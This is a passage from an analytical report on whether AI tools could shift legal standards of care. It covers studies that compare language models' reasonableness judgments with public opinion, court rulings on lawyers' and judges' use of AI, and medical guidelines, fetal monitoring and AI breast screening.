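The clearest evidence that people expect more care as a precaution becomes more common comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. The legal scholar Christopher Jaeger gave 99 people four descriptions of accidents and varied two facts about the precaution that the defendant did not take. Either 90% or 10% of people took it, and it was either worth its cost or too expensive. On a 21-point negligence scale, failing to take a common precaution scored 15.3 on average, compared with 10.3 for a rare one. Cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

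These judgments reverse the priorities of the Hand formula and give custom more weight than Hand did in the T. J. Hooper decision. If jurors reason this way about software, they could come to regard a widely used tool as compulsory even when it produces too many false alarms to be worth using. Jaeger told participants how common each precaution was, but jurors in a real case would hear competing accounts of what the profession does.

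### Language models as stand-ins for the public

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, law professor Yonathan Arbel repeated three studies, including Jaeger's, with language models. Arbel wanted to know whether models could estimate how ordinary people judge reasonableness, at a fraction of the cost of a survey. Because a model might do well on a familiar case if the textbook answer was in its training data, Arbel treated each fresh session as a separate participant, randomly assigned the facts of the case and measured how the answers changed. No session had access to another's answers, so a model could not adjust them to look consistent. Arbel ran each experiment with and without a description of an invented person for the model to play, and the scores below come from the sessions with a description. The models came from eight families, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5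 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

The negligence experiment used seven of the models and produced 5,529 usable answers. Like Jaeger's participants, all the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to whether a precaution was common than to whether it was worth its cost. But making a precaution common raised the models' negligence scores by 9.7 points, nearly twice the human figure, and making it worth its cost raised them by 4.4 points, about four times the human figure.

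The second experiment concerned consent. A shop clerk lies to a customer who wants reward points and plans to give the purchase away. The lie is about either what the product is or whether it earns points. People in the original study thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but also that the customer who heard it had consented more fully. Seven of the eight models reproduced this odd combination. But their consent ratings were much lower overall, averaging 2.1 and 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 and 4.7 for people.

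In the third experiment, a company promised no fees but charged $2.99 per payment under a clause in the fine print. People thought a court was more likely to enforce the fee than the customer was to have consented to it, and they rated its fairness lowest. All eight models gave the same ranking. Five models' answers were closer overall to those of ordinary people than to those of respondents with legal training, but with so few models this could be chance. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at measuring how much it matters.

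*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, compared people's and AI models' estimates of what is reasonable. About half of 500 participants gave a reasonable figure for each of 25 quantities, such as the length of a traffic stop or the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The other half gave an ideal figure. The researchers put the "reasonable" questions to 26 models from six developers, 20 times each, without asking them to play a role. The researchers judged that the models broadly tracked human opinion, but the distribution of the models' answers differed significantly from that of people's answers on 23 of the 25 questions.

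The models agreed with one another much more than people did. Almost all of them answered 24 hours for the landlord's notice. When asked what fee a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, they answered exactly $50 at least half the time, whereas a typical human answer was $75 away from the human median. Patel and colleagues observe that the models treated a legal standard as if it were a rule.

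Some answers also leaned towards governments and companies:

| Question | Human median | Model median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

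The models may well have found some of these answers in their training data, although the researchers consider this unlikely. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing people after a final order, and California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. A model that repeats a figure from a statute may be a good source on the law, but it is a poor guide to what the public would think if there were no statute.

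The models' answers also resembled those of men, white people, people over 45 and graduates more than those of other participants. The differences were small, and participants' answers varied little between these groups, so this result is weaker than the finding of uniformity.

In both papers, models captured broad patterns but got the numbers wrong. The results differed more sharply on which side the models favoured. In Arbel's experiments, the models were harder on businesses than ordinary people were, seeing less consent to the clerk's lies and rating the hidden fee as less fair. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, they allowed employers longer restrictions and expected less spending on safety than ordinary people did. The tasks may explain the difference. Arbel's cases featured an obvious deception, which training for good behaviour may lead models to condemn, while the 25 questions asked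 only for a number and mentioned no wrongdoing. The role descriptions may also have contributed, because they moved most models closer to ordinary people on the fee. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may answer differently.

### How a model's answers could become the standard

Arbel proposes several practical uses for language models. A judge could check an intuition about what consumers understand, a regulator could test a product label before paying for a survey, and a company could ask whether the average consumer would think its data security reasonable. At least one American federal judge has publicly considered a role for language models in interpreting legal texts. Use by companies could have the widest effect, because firms act on such advice without waiting for a court.

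The restriction on former employees shows how this might happen. The human median was six months and the model median was 12. If many employers asked a model what is reasonable and wrote 12 months into their contracts, such clauses would become common. If people treated common practice as reasonable here, as they did in Jaeger's study, the public would gradually come to accept them. A court would then find support for 12 months whether it consulted a model, a survey or industry custom. The model's figure, at first an error about public opinion, would have become accurate because people acted on it. Nobody has yet traced this sequence in practice, and in some places legislation on such clauses would stop it.

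Uniform answers would make the process faster and harder to notice. Human advisers would suggest a range of periods, so employers would adopt different ones and courts would keep seeing alternatives. If nearly every employer received the same answer, courts would have little evidence that another period was reasonable.

Arbel wants courts to treat a model's output as one piece of evidence, disclose the model and the prompt, and let each side respond with other models or prompts. This would expose the quirks of a single model, but it protects less against errors that models share. A landlord and a tenant could consult models from different companies and both get 24 hours as the answer. Arbel also recommends checking important results against surveys of real people, which would reveal a shared error unless the public had already adopted the models' answer.

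## Court decisions and professional rules on using, ignoring and consulting AI

As of December 2026, no court appears to have held anyone negligent for failing to use AI or for overriding it. Courts have come closest to the question with lawyers, because judges see how lawyers work when the two sides dispute costs or the exchange of documents. A few judges have also consulted language models themselves about what a word ordinarily means or what most people know.

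### Legal research costs in Ontario

Lawyers often cite *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018) as the case in which a judge penalised a legal team for not using AI. The plaintiff had sued over an injury on someone else's property, and Justice Whitten had to decide how much of the defendant's legal costs the plaintiff should pay. In Ontario the losing side usually pays part of the winner's costs, but only those the judge considers reasonable.

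Whitten disallowed the bill's $900 charge for "legal research". The case was not complicated and called for little research, according to CAN-TECH Law's *Nine Hundred Dollar legal research charge disallowed on costs motion* (2019). Above the Law's *Judge Penalizes Lawyers for Not Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that he also doubted that a lawyer with experience of landlords' liability needed outside help, and asked why anyone should pay for precedents that the Canadian Legal Information Institute publishes free. After giving these reasons, he added that if the lawyers had used AI, "no doubt counsel's preparation time would have been significantly reduced".

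Whitten cut the defendant's claim for expenses by $11,404.08 and awarded costs of $20,000, according to Balakrishnan's *Judge says AI could have been used*. The $900 research charge was less than 8% of that reduction. He also refused to make the plaintiff cover $5,500 that the defendant had paid under an earlier order for questionable conduct in the case, according to LexisNexis' *Judge Slams Attorney for Not Using AI in Court*. He would probably have refused the research charge even if AI had not existed. CRIV Blog's *In Canada, Artificial Intelligence is coming… for your legal research fees?* (2018) therefore classes the remark as likely dicta, a comment that the decision does not depend on and that later courts need not follow.

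Whitten did not elaborate on his remark about AI. LexisNexis, which sells legal research software, finds this promising because judges speak just as matter-of-factly about tools that everyone already accepts. But his brevity could just as well mean that he had not thought much about it. The remark also does not specify which tool lawyers should use or how much time it should save them.

The headlines overstated the ruling and may have influenced lawyers' expectations more than the ruling did. Isi Caulder, an intellectual property lawyer, told Law Times that the judge was in effect asking lawyers why they charge for work they could do more efficiently. A lawyer who read only the coverage could conclude that courts already required AI.

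An expectation that lawyers will use AI can easily develop in disputes about legal costs, because a judge can refuse a fee without finding that the lawyer was careless or that anyone was harmed. The judge need only decide that the other side should not pay for hours that AI would have saved.

### Searching documents with software

The longest series of rulings concerns discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers traditionally searched large collections by keyword. In technology-assisted review, they label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the labels and ranks the rest. Someone then has to choose a cut-off score below which no one will read the documents, and this cut-off encodes a norm about how thorough a search needs to be.

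Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in the federal trial court in Manhattan, became the first judge to approve the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), according to Bloomberg BNA's *Judge Peck Party's Preference Trumps TAR*. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he called it settled law that courts would let a party use the software if it wanted to. He also said in that case that nobody could force a party to use it, according to the blog Discovery Advocate.

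Pauline Hyles tested that limit in 2016. She was suing New York City for workplace discrimination and asked Peck to make the city search its files with the software. The city preferred keyword searches. It objected to the software's cost and doubted that the two sides, given their history of arguing over the search, could agree on a sample to train it (Seyfarth, *Judge Peck Won't Force Use of TAR*, 2016).

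In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), Peck agreed with Hyles that the software was the best and most efficient search tool for most cases. He added that newer versions, which keep learning throughout the review, avoid the problem of the initial sample. But he answered her request with "a decisive 'NO'", relying on a principle from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that the party holding the documents chooses how to search them. He ended by writing, as ComplexDiscovery quotes, that the software might one day be "so widely used that it might be unreasonable" to decline it, but "We are not there yet." The law firm McGuireWoods agreed in January 2017 that the software was not yet the standard for document review.

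Peck was the software's leading advocate among judges, so his refusal is stronger evidence against a duty than a sceptic's would be. But it is the view of one trial judge and does not bind others. The test in his prediction also differs from the one Hand used for the tugboats' radios. Hand was willing to require a cheap and useful device that most of the trade had not adopted, whereas Peck would have waited until most lawyers used the software, even though he had already found it superior.

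The rulings may differ because the judges ruled at different stages. Hand ruled after a loss and asked whether the owners had taken reasonable care. Hyles wanted a court to dictate the city's method before anyone knew whether its keyword search would fail. A judge who refuses to impose a tool in advance could still find later that a search without it had missed too much. The judge would then be faulting the search's results without adopting the software's cut-off as the legal test.

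### Professional rules and invented citations

In July 2024, the American Bar Association addressed newer tools in its Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI (software that produces text or other content on request). Most states base their rules of conduct for lawyers on the association's model rules, but its opinions are only advisory. Formal Opinion 512 calls it "conceivable" that lawyers will eventually have to use generative AI to do certain tasks competently. Like Peck's remark, this is a forecast, and it gives no date and does not specify how common or how accurate the tools must first become.

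The opinion's current rules mostly concern lawyers who choose to use AI. These lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits, protect clients' confidences, and check the output as closely as the task requires. Those who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they actually spend, so the client gets any saving. For lawyers who use AI, this makes Whitten's aside about preparation time ordinary billing practice.

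Courts have meanwhile punished lawyers who trusted AI tools too much. Language models sometimes produce convincing references to cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known example, a New York judge fined the lawyers $5,000. Advocate's *AI in the courts* describes its writer's earlier expectation that the publicity would end the problem. But lawyers kept making the same mistake, and penalties began to climb, though not in every case. In January 2025 a federal judge in California fined a criminal defence lawyer $1,500 in *United States v. Hayes*.

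In the Ontario case of *Ko v. Li* (2025), Justice Myers could not find some of the cases a lawyer had cited in her written argument, and he suspected that AI had invented them. He ordered her to explain why he should not hold her in contempt of court. He stressed that lawyers must read the cases they rely on and check AI output before submitting it.

That duty is much older than chatbots. Enforcing it does not change the standard under Gibson's second condition for feedback, which is that practice must differ from what the law already requires. But Ontario had also changed its rules of procedure in 2024 to make lawyers certify that the authorities in their written arguments are genuine, even if they have never used a chatbot. Unreliable software had therefore led to a new task for the whole profession, although the rule-makers were guarding against the software and took no norm from it.

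The duty to check also limits any future duty to use AI. Suppose a research task takes five hours without a tool. With one, a lawyer has a draft after an hour but needs two more to read every case it cites. The tool then saves two hours, half of what it would save without the checking. A judge who reduced the lawyer's recoverable costs for not using AI would need to allow for the time spent checking.

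### Claims for failing to use or follow AI

No reported judgment from 2025 or 2026, in medicine or any other field, appears to have decided whether failing to use an AI tool, or rejecting its advice, was negligent. Courts have therefore not yet tested the predictions of Froomkin and colleagues or the reactions of mock jurors.

Such a claim would be hard to prove. A patient would have to show that the hospital could have had the tool, that a careful doctor would have used it, and that it would have prevented the injury. An expert could run the software on the old scan, but a version released since the injury might catch a bleed that the earlier one would have missed. A client whose lawyer overlooked a precedent would have to show that AI would have found it and that citing it would have changed the result.

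Time is another obstacle, because malpractice suits often take years and many of the tools are new. The 2024 restatement on medical malpractice may help future patients by giving less protection to doctors who followed customary practice, but it does not apply in a state until the courts there adopt it. For now, the lack of judgments favours neither side, since courts have not rejected such claims either.

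### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Language models can influence law more directly when judges consult them. American courts usually give an undefined word in a contract or statute its ordinary meaning, which is how a typical speaker would understand it. A model's answer about what a word covers works as a rule about conduct if a court uses it to decide who is insured or how long someone spends in prison.

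The first prominent example came from Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024) concerned James Snell, who had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. After a child was injured on it, he wanted his insurer to defend him in the resulting lawsuit. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word.

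Newsom first looked up "landscaping" in dictionaries. Some definitions seemed to require plants and others an improvement in appearance, yet he had once regraded his own yard for purely practical reasons and thought of that as landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why. So one of his clerks asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and the answer covered changes to land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", including paths and fences. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered that it could be, while Google's Bard was more equivocal.

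None of this affected the result. The court ruled against Snell because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. Newsom described the queries in a concurrence, a separate opinion that agrees with the outcome but does not bind later courts. His conclusion on whether language models are useful in interpretation was "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

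His main argument was that ordinary meaning depends on how people use words, and the models learn from hundreds of billions of words of everyday text, from novels to online comments. He conceded that this text excludes speech that never reaches the internet, which could leave some groups underrepresented. He also thought that judges could be more open about using a chatbot than about using dictionaries, because they can publish the full question and answer, whereas they rarely explain why they chose one dictionary's definition over another's.

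Just over three months later, Newsom consulted AI again in *United States v. Deleon*. The defendant had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the sentencing guidelines prescribed a tougher sentence if anyone was "physically restrained". Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. He asked ChatGPT, then asked Claude the same question twice. Claude's second answer differed slightly from its first, which worried him, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat every time.

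All 30 answers described some tangible force, such as a person's grip, handcuffs or a locked room. This supported Newsom's view that a threat alone is not physical restraint. The court upheld the sentence anyway, because its earlier decisions had held that keeping a victim in place at gunpoint counts as physical restraint (Eleventh Circuit, 2024). Newsom agreed with a colleague that the full court should reconsider those decisions. If it overturns them and cites the models' answers, those answers will have helped to change sentencing law.

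Newsom came to find the small differences between answers reassuring. He reasoned that people stopped in the street would also phrase their definitions differently, and that what their answers had in common would be the ordinary meaning. But 30 answers from three models are a poor substitute for answers from 30 people. Patel and colleagues found that models agree with one another far more than people do, so what the models' answers have in common may reflect similar training. Judges disagree about what the phrase means. Newsom's colleague counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun, and four that side with the Eleventh Circuit's precedents.

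### A dog in a hot car

*Ross v. United States* (2025), decided by the D.C. Court of Appeals, came closer to the question of careful conduct. In September 2023, Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car in Washington for about an hour and twenty minutes with all four windows lowered a few inches. It was 98°F outside, and firefighters freed the dog before she returned. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, although nobody had measured the temperature in the car and an animal control officer testified that the dog looked fine. The government argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions.

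Two of the three appeal judges reversed the conviction, holding that common knowledge could not fill the gaps in the evidence. Deahl dissented. To test his sense of what people know, he asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long, at that temperature, with the windows down a few inches. The answer was an unqualified yes. He then asked about an earlier case, in which the court had overturned the conviction of someone who left a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F, and the answer was that it depended on several factors. Both answers matched his view of how the cases should be decided.

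Deahl argued only that a claim is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. He did not treat the chatbot as a measure of common knowledge, since it also correctly identified element 41 as niobium, which few people know. The majority shared his doubts about the chatbot and added a counterexample. In an earlier case, the court had found too little evidence that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth $1,000. When the majority asked ChatGPT about such a car, it gave a likely value of $3,000 to $5,000.

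Deahl replied by asking ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal cases. ChatGPT now answered that this was likely but depended on the car's condition and mileage. The new wording brought the answer into line with the earlier decision. Two opposing judges had thus each obtained a helpful answer about the same car by choosing what to ask. Deahl's question about the dog was also selective, because it omitted the officer's testimony and the shade, which the majority thought might have kept the car cooler.

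Howard, who joined the majority, wrote separately about the risks. AI systems can be biased, and some learn from what users type. If a judge uploaded the briefs in a case before the court had announced who would hear it, the company's records could reveal the judge's identity. A draft opinion might also appear in another user's chat. He saw no such danger in his colleagues' general questions, and he approved of their experiments because neither had let the AI make the decision.

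### Whether the answers can be trusted

According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), supporters of these experiments hope that models will approximate how most people read a text, limit judges' freedom to pick a convenient dictionary, and make research cheap. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (2025), Waldon, Schneider and colleagues argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly what legal texts mean. Kevin Tobia, one of the co-authors, also worked on the chemotherapy experiment.

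They cite tests by Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. It answered with a plain yes 68 times and with reservations 32 times. When Lee and Egbert told it that its yes was wrong and asked again, it answered that landscaping typically does not include trampolines.

A careful judge could avoid both problems by repeating the question and not arguing with the answers. Waldon and colleagues therefore tested wording that a judge might use in good faith. When they added "If not, what would you call it?" to the trampoline question, the answer changed from a qualified yes to "not typically". When they asked what kinds of meanings people associate with "physically restrained", the list grew to include emotional and psychological restraint, which could have helped the prosecution in *Deleon*. They ran each question once on one small model and present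 the results only as a demonstration that the risk exists.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, ran a much larger test. They asked 15 models about 138 invented insurance disputes that researchers had already put to more than 1,300 Americans, wording each question nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others added a negative. A model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

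That count exaggerates the problem for a judge, who is unlikely to ask whether a chatbot disagrees that someone is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were fully consistent only a third of the time. GPT-4 came closest to human opinion. With the plainest wording and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it matched the majority in 83% of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. It made some odd mistakes. In one dispute, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

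The models in this test are now old and many were small, so current ones may well handle negatives and reordered options better. But more capable models would not necessarily estimate public opinion more accurately, because a model that reasons more like a lawyer could read less like an ordinary person. Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

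Waldon and colleagues do see a use for chatbots in suggesting arguments a judge may have overlooked. Such an argument would affect the law only if the judge found it convincing on its merits. A chatbot's direct answer about ordinary meaning is harder to assess, because its authority comes from the claim that the model reflects how people talk.

An AI's answer may have lasting effects even if the court doesn't use it, because judges' opinions are public and developers train models on public text. A future model asked whether installing a trampoline is "landscaping" might draw on the debate over *Snell*, and a judge could mistake its answer for independent evidence of how people use the word.

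### Disputes that leave no published decision

Published opinions give an incomplete picture of how AI affects legal standards. If one party asks for software-assisted review and the other agrees, no judge has to rule on it. Many decisions on costs attract no attention, and *Cass* might have been forgotten if Whitten had left out one sentence. Judges who write about AI are unusual, and Peck and Newsom were both enthusiasts who chose to explain themselves. Newsom published his questions voluntarily, but other judges may consult a chatbot without mentioning it.

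Settlements are the largest gap in the record of court decisions. A hospital might settle with a patient whose radiologist overruled an AI flag, then tell its radiologists to order a follow-up scan after every flag. The software's threshold would then determine when they order those scans, and there would be no judgment for anyone to cite or appeal. Other patients may drop their claims because no expert will testify that a careful doctor would have followed the software. Malpractice insurers see both kinds of case, so their records of closed claims could show a change in the standard of care years before a court announces one.

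## Medical guidelines, clinical software and the standard of care

A clinical practice guideline is a published recommendation from a medical body on how to treat a condition. *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) cites a count of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 organisations. If a guideline recommends that doctors use a program or act on its score, a court could adopt the program's threshold just by accepting the guideline. How likely that is depends on how much weight courts give to guidelines.

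### How a guideline reaches a jury

American law treats a guideline as hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Its writers are not in court to answer questions, so a lawyer usually needs an expert witness to introduce it. Under the federal rules, the expert must either rely on the guideline in testimony or be asked about it on cross-examination, and an expert or the judge must accept it as a reliable authority. The lawyer may then read the relevant passage aloud, but the jurors do not receive the document as an exhibit.

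A patient's expert may cite a guideline to show what the doctor should have done, and a doctor's expert may cite one to show that the treatment was sound. Where custom defines the standard of care, though, common practice can outweigh a guideline. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters 2024) gives the example of diabetes. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces complications, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year, so a doctor who skipped the tests was doing what most colleagues did.

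A doctor who follows a guideline can also lose in court because the guideline differs from customary practice. In one trial, a jury rejected several national guidelines that advised caution about a blood test for prostate cancer. A few states once tried to prevent such results by giving doctors a form of immunity if they complied with official guidelines. Legal scholars widely criticised those laws, which also barred patients from using a doctor's non-compliance as evidence.

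### What competent doctors would accept

Section 5 of the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement changes the question a jury has to answer by defining reasonable care as care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers in the same or similar circumstances". A common practice can fail this test if doctors themselves would call it poor. Peters, who advised the drafters, recalls that cancer surgeons were once so sure of radical mastectomy that they held up clinical trials of it for decades. The operation proved worthless, but under a standard based purely on custom it was the legally safe choice for surgeons.

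The new test gives juries less freedom than Hand claimed for courts in the tugboat case. Hall (2026), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, stresses that the profession's view of competence still governs. If doctors agree on how to do something, jurors may not substitute their own opinion. Widespread use of an AI tool would therefore not be enough to make it compulsory. A patient would need evidence that competent doctors consider it unacceptable to work without the tool. In principle, doctors could reach that view while most hospitals still lacked the tool.

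Under Section 6(b), a doctor who complied with a "relevant and authoritative" guideline may use that fact to rebut the patient's claim, and the jury may treat it as sufficient proof that the care was acceptable. This is prima facie evidence, which is enough to support a finding unless the other side overcomes it.

Hall adapts an example from the restatement's commentary. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, recommends mammograms every two years for women without a raised risk of breast cancer. A doctor explains the pros and cons to a low-risk patient and tells her she does not need a mammogram every year. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she learns she has stage 3 cancer. Her expert testifies that annual screening would have caught it earlier. Under section 6(b), the doctor can rely on the task force's recommendation to get the case to a jury, without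 hiring an expert to contradict the patient's.

Now suppose the patient has no expert and relies on the American Cancer Society's recommendation of annual screening. She loses before the case reaches a jury, because the guideline is relevant evidence but is not enough to show negligence without expert testimony.

### Stewart and Peck against Hall

Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, two lawyers for injured patients who advised on the restatement and lost the argument there, object mainly to this difference in treatment. They call section 6(b) a "safe harbor" that lets doctors use a guideline in their defense but does not let patients use the same guideline against them. No court, they write, has ever given guidelines a different role depending on which side offers them. They also object that a guideline cannot be cross-examined, and that many are out of date, contradict one another or serve the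 interests of the societies that issue them.

Hall, one of the three scholars who drafted the restatement as its reporters, replied that medicine often has more than one acceptable approach. Following one of them therefore shows that a doctor acted competently, but departing from it does not show incompetence, because the doctor may have followed another. American courts already reason this way about drug labels. They accept following the approved instructions as initial proof of careful prescribing, but they do not treat prescribing a drug for another purpose as proof of negligence by itself, because doctors often have good reason to do it.

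Hall also argues that his critics exaggerate the rule's effect. Section 6(b) does not change the hearsay rules, and according to its commentary, a doctor will usually need some expert testimony to show that a guideline is authoritative and applies to the patient. Jurors may still side with the patient's expert. Hall is therefore right that the rule is weaker than a safe harbour.

Stewart and Peck make the stronger argument about precedent. The reporters themselves acknowledged that the provision relies more on general principles than on extensive case law. Their closest case is *Arpin v. United States* (2008), in which a federal appeals court rejected an expert's claim that supervisors must personally examine every patient a trainee has seen. The court cited Medicare's payment rules, which do not require it. But it found the supervisor negligent on other grounds, so Stewart and Peck dismiss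 the discussion as a passing comment. The opinion still shows how a billing rule can become evidence of what careful doctors do.

Neither side has a decisive argument about the quality of guidelines. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), a court refused to rely on guidelines that two pathology societies had written partly to protect their members in litigation. Medical bodies have also had to revise influential rules, including an opioid dose limit and a kidney formula. Hall answers that hired experts have biases too, and often know little about how their colleagues practice beyond what they have seen themselves. That comparison is fair for a guideline based on a thorough review of evidence, but it doesn't justify relying on a poor one, so much depends on how strictly judges apply the word "authoritative".

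Hall's logic is weakest where a guideline sets a minimum that no respectable doctor disputes. Departing from such a guideline would be strong evidence of negligence, but the patient would still need an expert to say so. This may make little difference, since patients usually need an expert anyway to show that the mistake caused the injury.

Because of this asymmetry, a guideline endorsing an AI tool would protect doctors who use the tool before it put those who don't at legal risk. That protection might be enough to spread the tool. The reporters hoped that guidelines advising restraint would have the opposite effect. They described a "cyclonic tendency" for custom to keep raising the intensity of care, the same loop Gibson described, and they wanted doctors to be able to skip a needless test without fear of a jury. Section 6(b) could therefore slow the loop or speed it up, depending on what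 the guidelines recommend.

### Which states have followed

No state appears to have adopted section 6(b). Coleman reports in *The Asymmetrical Shield*, a podcast by a practising hospital doctor, that no court has applied it as binding law. He adds that the Texas Supreme Court cited section 5 in 2024 and a section on employers' liability in 2025, but citing a section does not amount to adopting it. The US Supreme Court referred to the restatement in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026. According to The ALI Adviser, the majority cited the restatement's rules on patients who agree to unusual treatment, and the dissent quoted its definition of the standard of care. The case was about free speech and a state ban on conversion therapy, so it did not settle any question about malpractice.

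The shift away from custom began before the restatement. Peters counted 12 states and other jurisdictions that had expressly rejected custom as the test by 2000, and nine more that had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard. Other courts have kept custom. In 2017 Wisconsin's highest court upheld a decision stating that customary care need not be scientifically proven, and in 2018 Nebraska's highest court defined the standard by customary practice. According to Coleman, Alabama still compares doctors with others in the same general neighbourhood.

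An exact count is impossible because many states contradict themselves. Stewart and Peck list jury instructions from every state, including Nebraska and Wisconsin, as examples of the reasonable-provider standard. A doctor in either of those two states could face one test at trial and another on appeal. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* therefore advises doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

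### What doctors did when the law changed

The best evidence that doctors respond to a new legal standard comes from an older reform. American courts once compared a doctor only with others in the same locality, partly because country doctors lacked the equipment and training available in city hospitals. States replaced this rule with a national standard at different times over several decades.

Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used these changes to test whether the law affects treatment. He measured how far each state's rates of various treatments and diagnostic procedures were from the national rates. If doctors pay attention to the legal standard, the gap should shrink after a state requires them to practise like the rest of the country. He estimated that it shrank by 30 to 50 per cent.

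Suppose that 20 in every 100 patients with a certain condition have an operation nationally, but 30 in 100 do in one state. After the change, the gap of 10 would shrink to between 5 and 7, so the state would operate on 25 to 27 in 100. A state that began at 10 in 100 would rise to between 13 and 15. Because the same legal reform can increase treatment in one state and reduce it in another, a general growth in defensive medicine is an unlikely explanation.

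States changed their laws at different dates, which also helps to separate the effect of the law from that of new journals and drugs. These reach the whole country at about the same time, so they should narrow the gap in every state, not especially in those that have just changed their law. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), a later study of surgery by county with Frakes as lead author, also found that local rates moved towards the national rate. The effect was stronger in rural counties, where one would expect the old local rule to have mattered most.

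States did not adopt the new rule at random, which leaves some doubt about its effect. A court might abandon the local standard because doctors in its state already train and practise like those elsewhere, and part of the convergence would then have happened without the ruling. Frakes also found no associated change in patients' health. The added treatments may have done as little good as the abandoned ones, in which case the rule would have made practice more uniform without improving it, or the health measures may have been too crude to detect a difference.

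Frakes's findings cover only the step from law to practice. The courts changed the standard first, for reasons unrelated to machines, and doctors then adjusted. A feedback loop also requires influence in the other direction, from a tool in common use to the standard that courts apply. Both rules in his study also judged doctors by custom, which was local under the old rule and national under the new one. Doctors may find it harder to adjust to a test of competence, because a national treatment rate is easier to observe than what colleagues would consider acceptable.

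### The fetal monitor and the trials

Electronic fetal monitoring is the clearest case of a machine influencing the legal standard. It became standard in American births despite disappointing trials. In 2017 the Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers that reviews medical evidence, published an updated review by Alfirevic, Devane and colleagues, *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM) for fetal assessment during labour*. It combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women and compared continuous monitoring mainly with listening to the fetal heartbeat at intervals.

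| Outcome | Change with continuous monitoring |
|---|---|
| Seizures in newborns | 50% lower |
| Deaths around the time of birth | 14% lower, not statistically significant |
| Cerebral palsy | 75% higher, not statistically significant |
| Caesarean births | 63% higher |
| Births with forceps or suction | 15% higher |

Seizures are rare and caesareans are common, so similar percentage changes mean very different numbers of cases. Suppose 10,000 women give birth without continuous monitoring, 30 of the babies have seizures and 1,000 of the women have caesareans. On the review's estimates, continuously monitoring all of them would prevent 15 seizures and add 630 caesareans. The result for cerebral palsy matters most for the law, since parents often sue over brain damage at birth. Only two trials measured it, and there was no sign in either that monitoring prevents it.

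The first fetal heart monitors brought a norm of constant observation, and rules for reading the tracings followed. Since 2008, American specialists have sorted tracings into three categories and treated a baseline heart rate of 110 to 160 beats per minute as normal. Developers later built such judgments into software that alerts staff to worrying patterns. The INFANT Collaborative Group tested one such system in about 46,000 births in Britain and Ireland, and reported in 2017 that 0.7 per cent of babies had a poor outcome whether or not the software was used. That system predates current AI, but the result is a reason not to assume that a rule is useful because a machine applies it consistently.

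Electronic monitoring became part of the standard of care through common practice, but a guideline may remove it. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised in 2019 that staff can offer low-risk women intermittent listening instead. An obstetrician who does so departs from what most American hospitals do, which would be legally risky under a standard based on custom. Under section 6(b), she could present the college's advice to the jury as initial proof of reasonable care.

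### AI in breast screening

AI-supported mammography has much stronger evidence behind it than the fetal monitor had when it spread. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to a system in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could also see the software's marks on suspicious areas. The cut-off at 10 is an encoded norm because it determines which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads.

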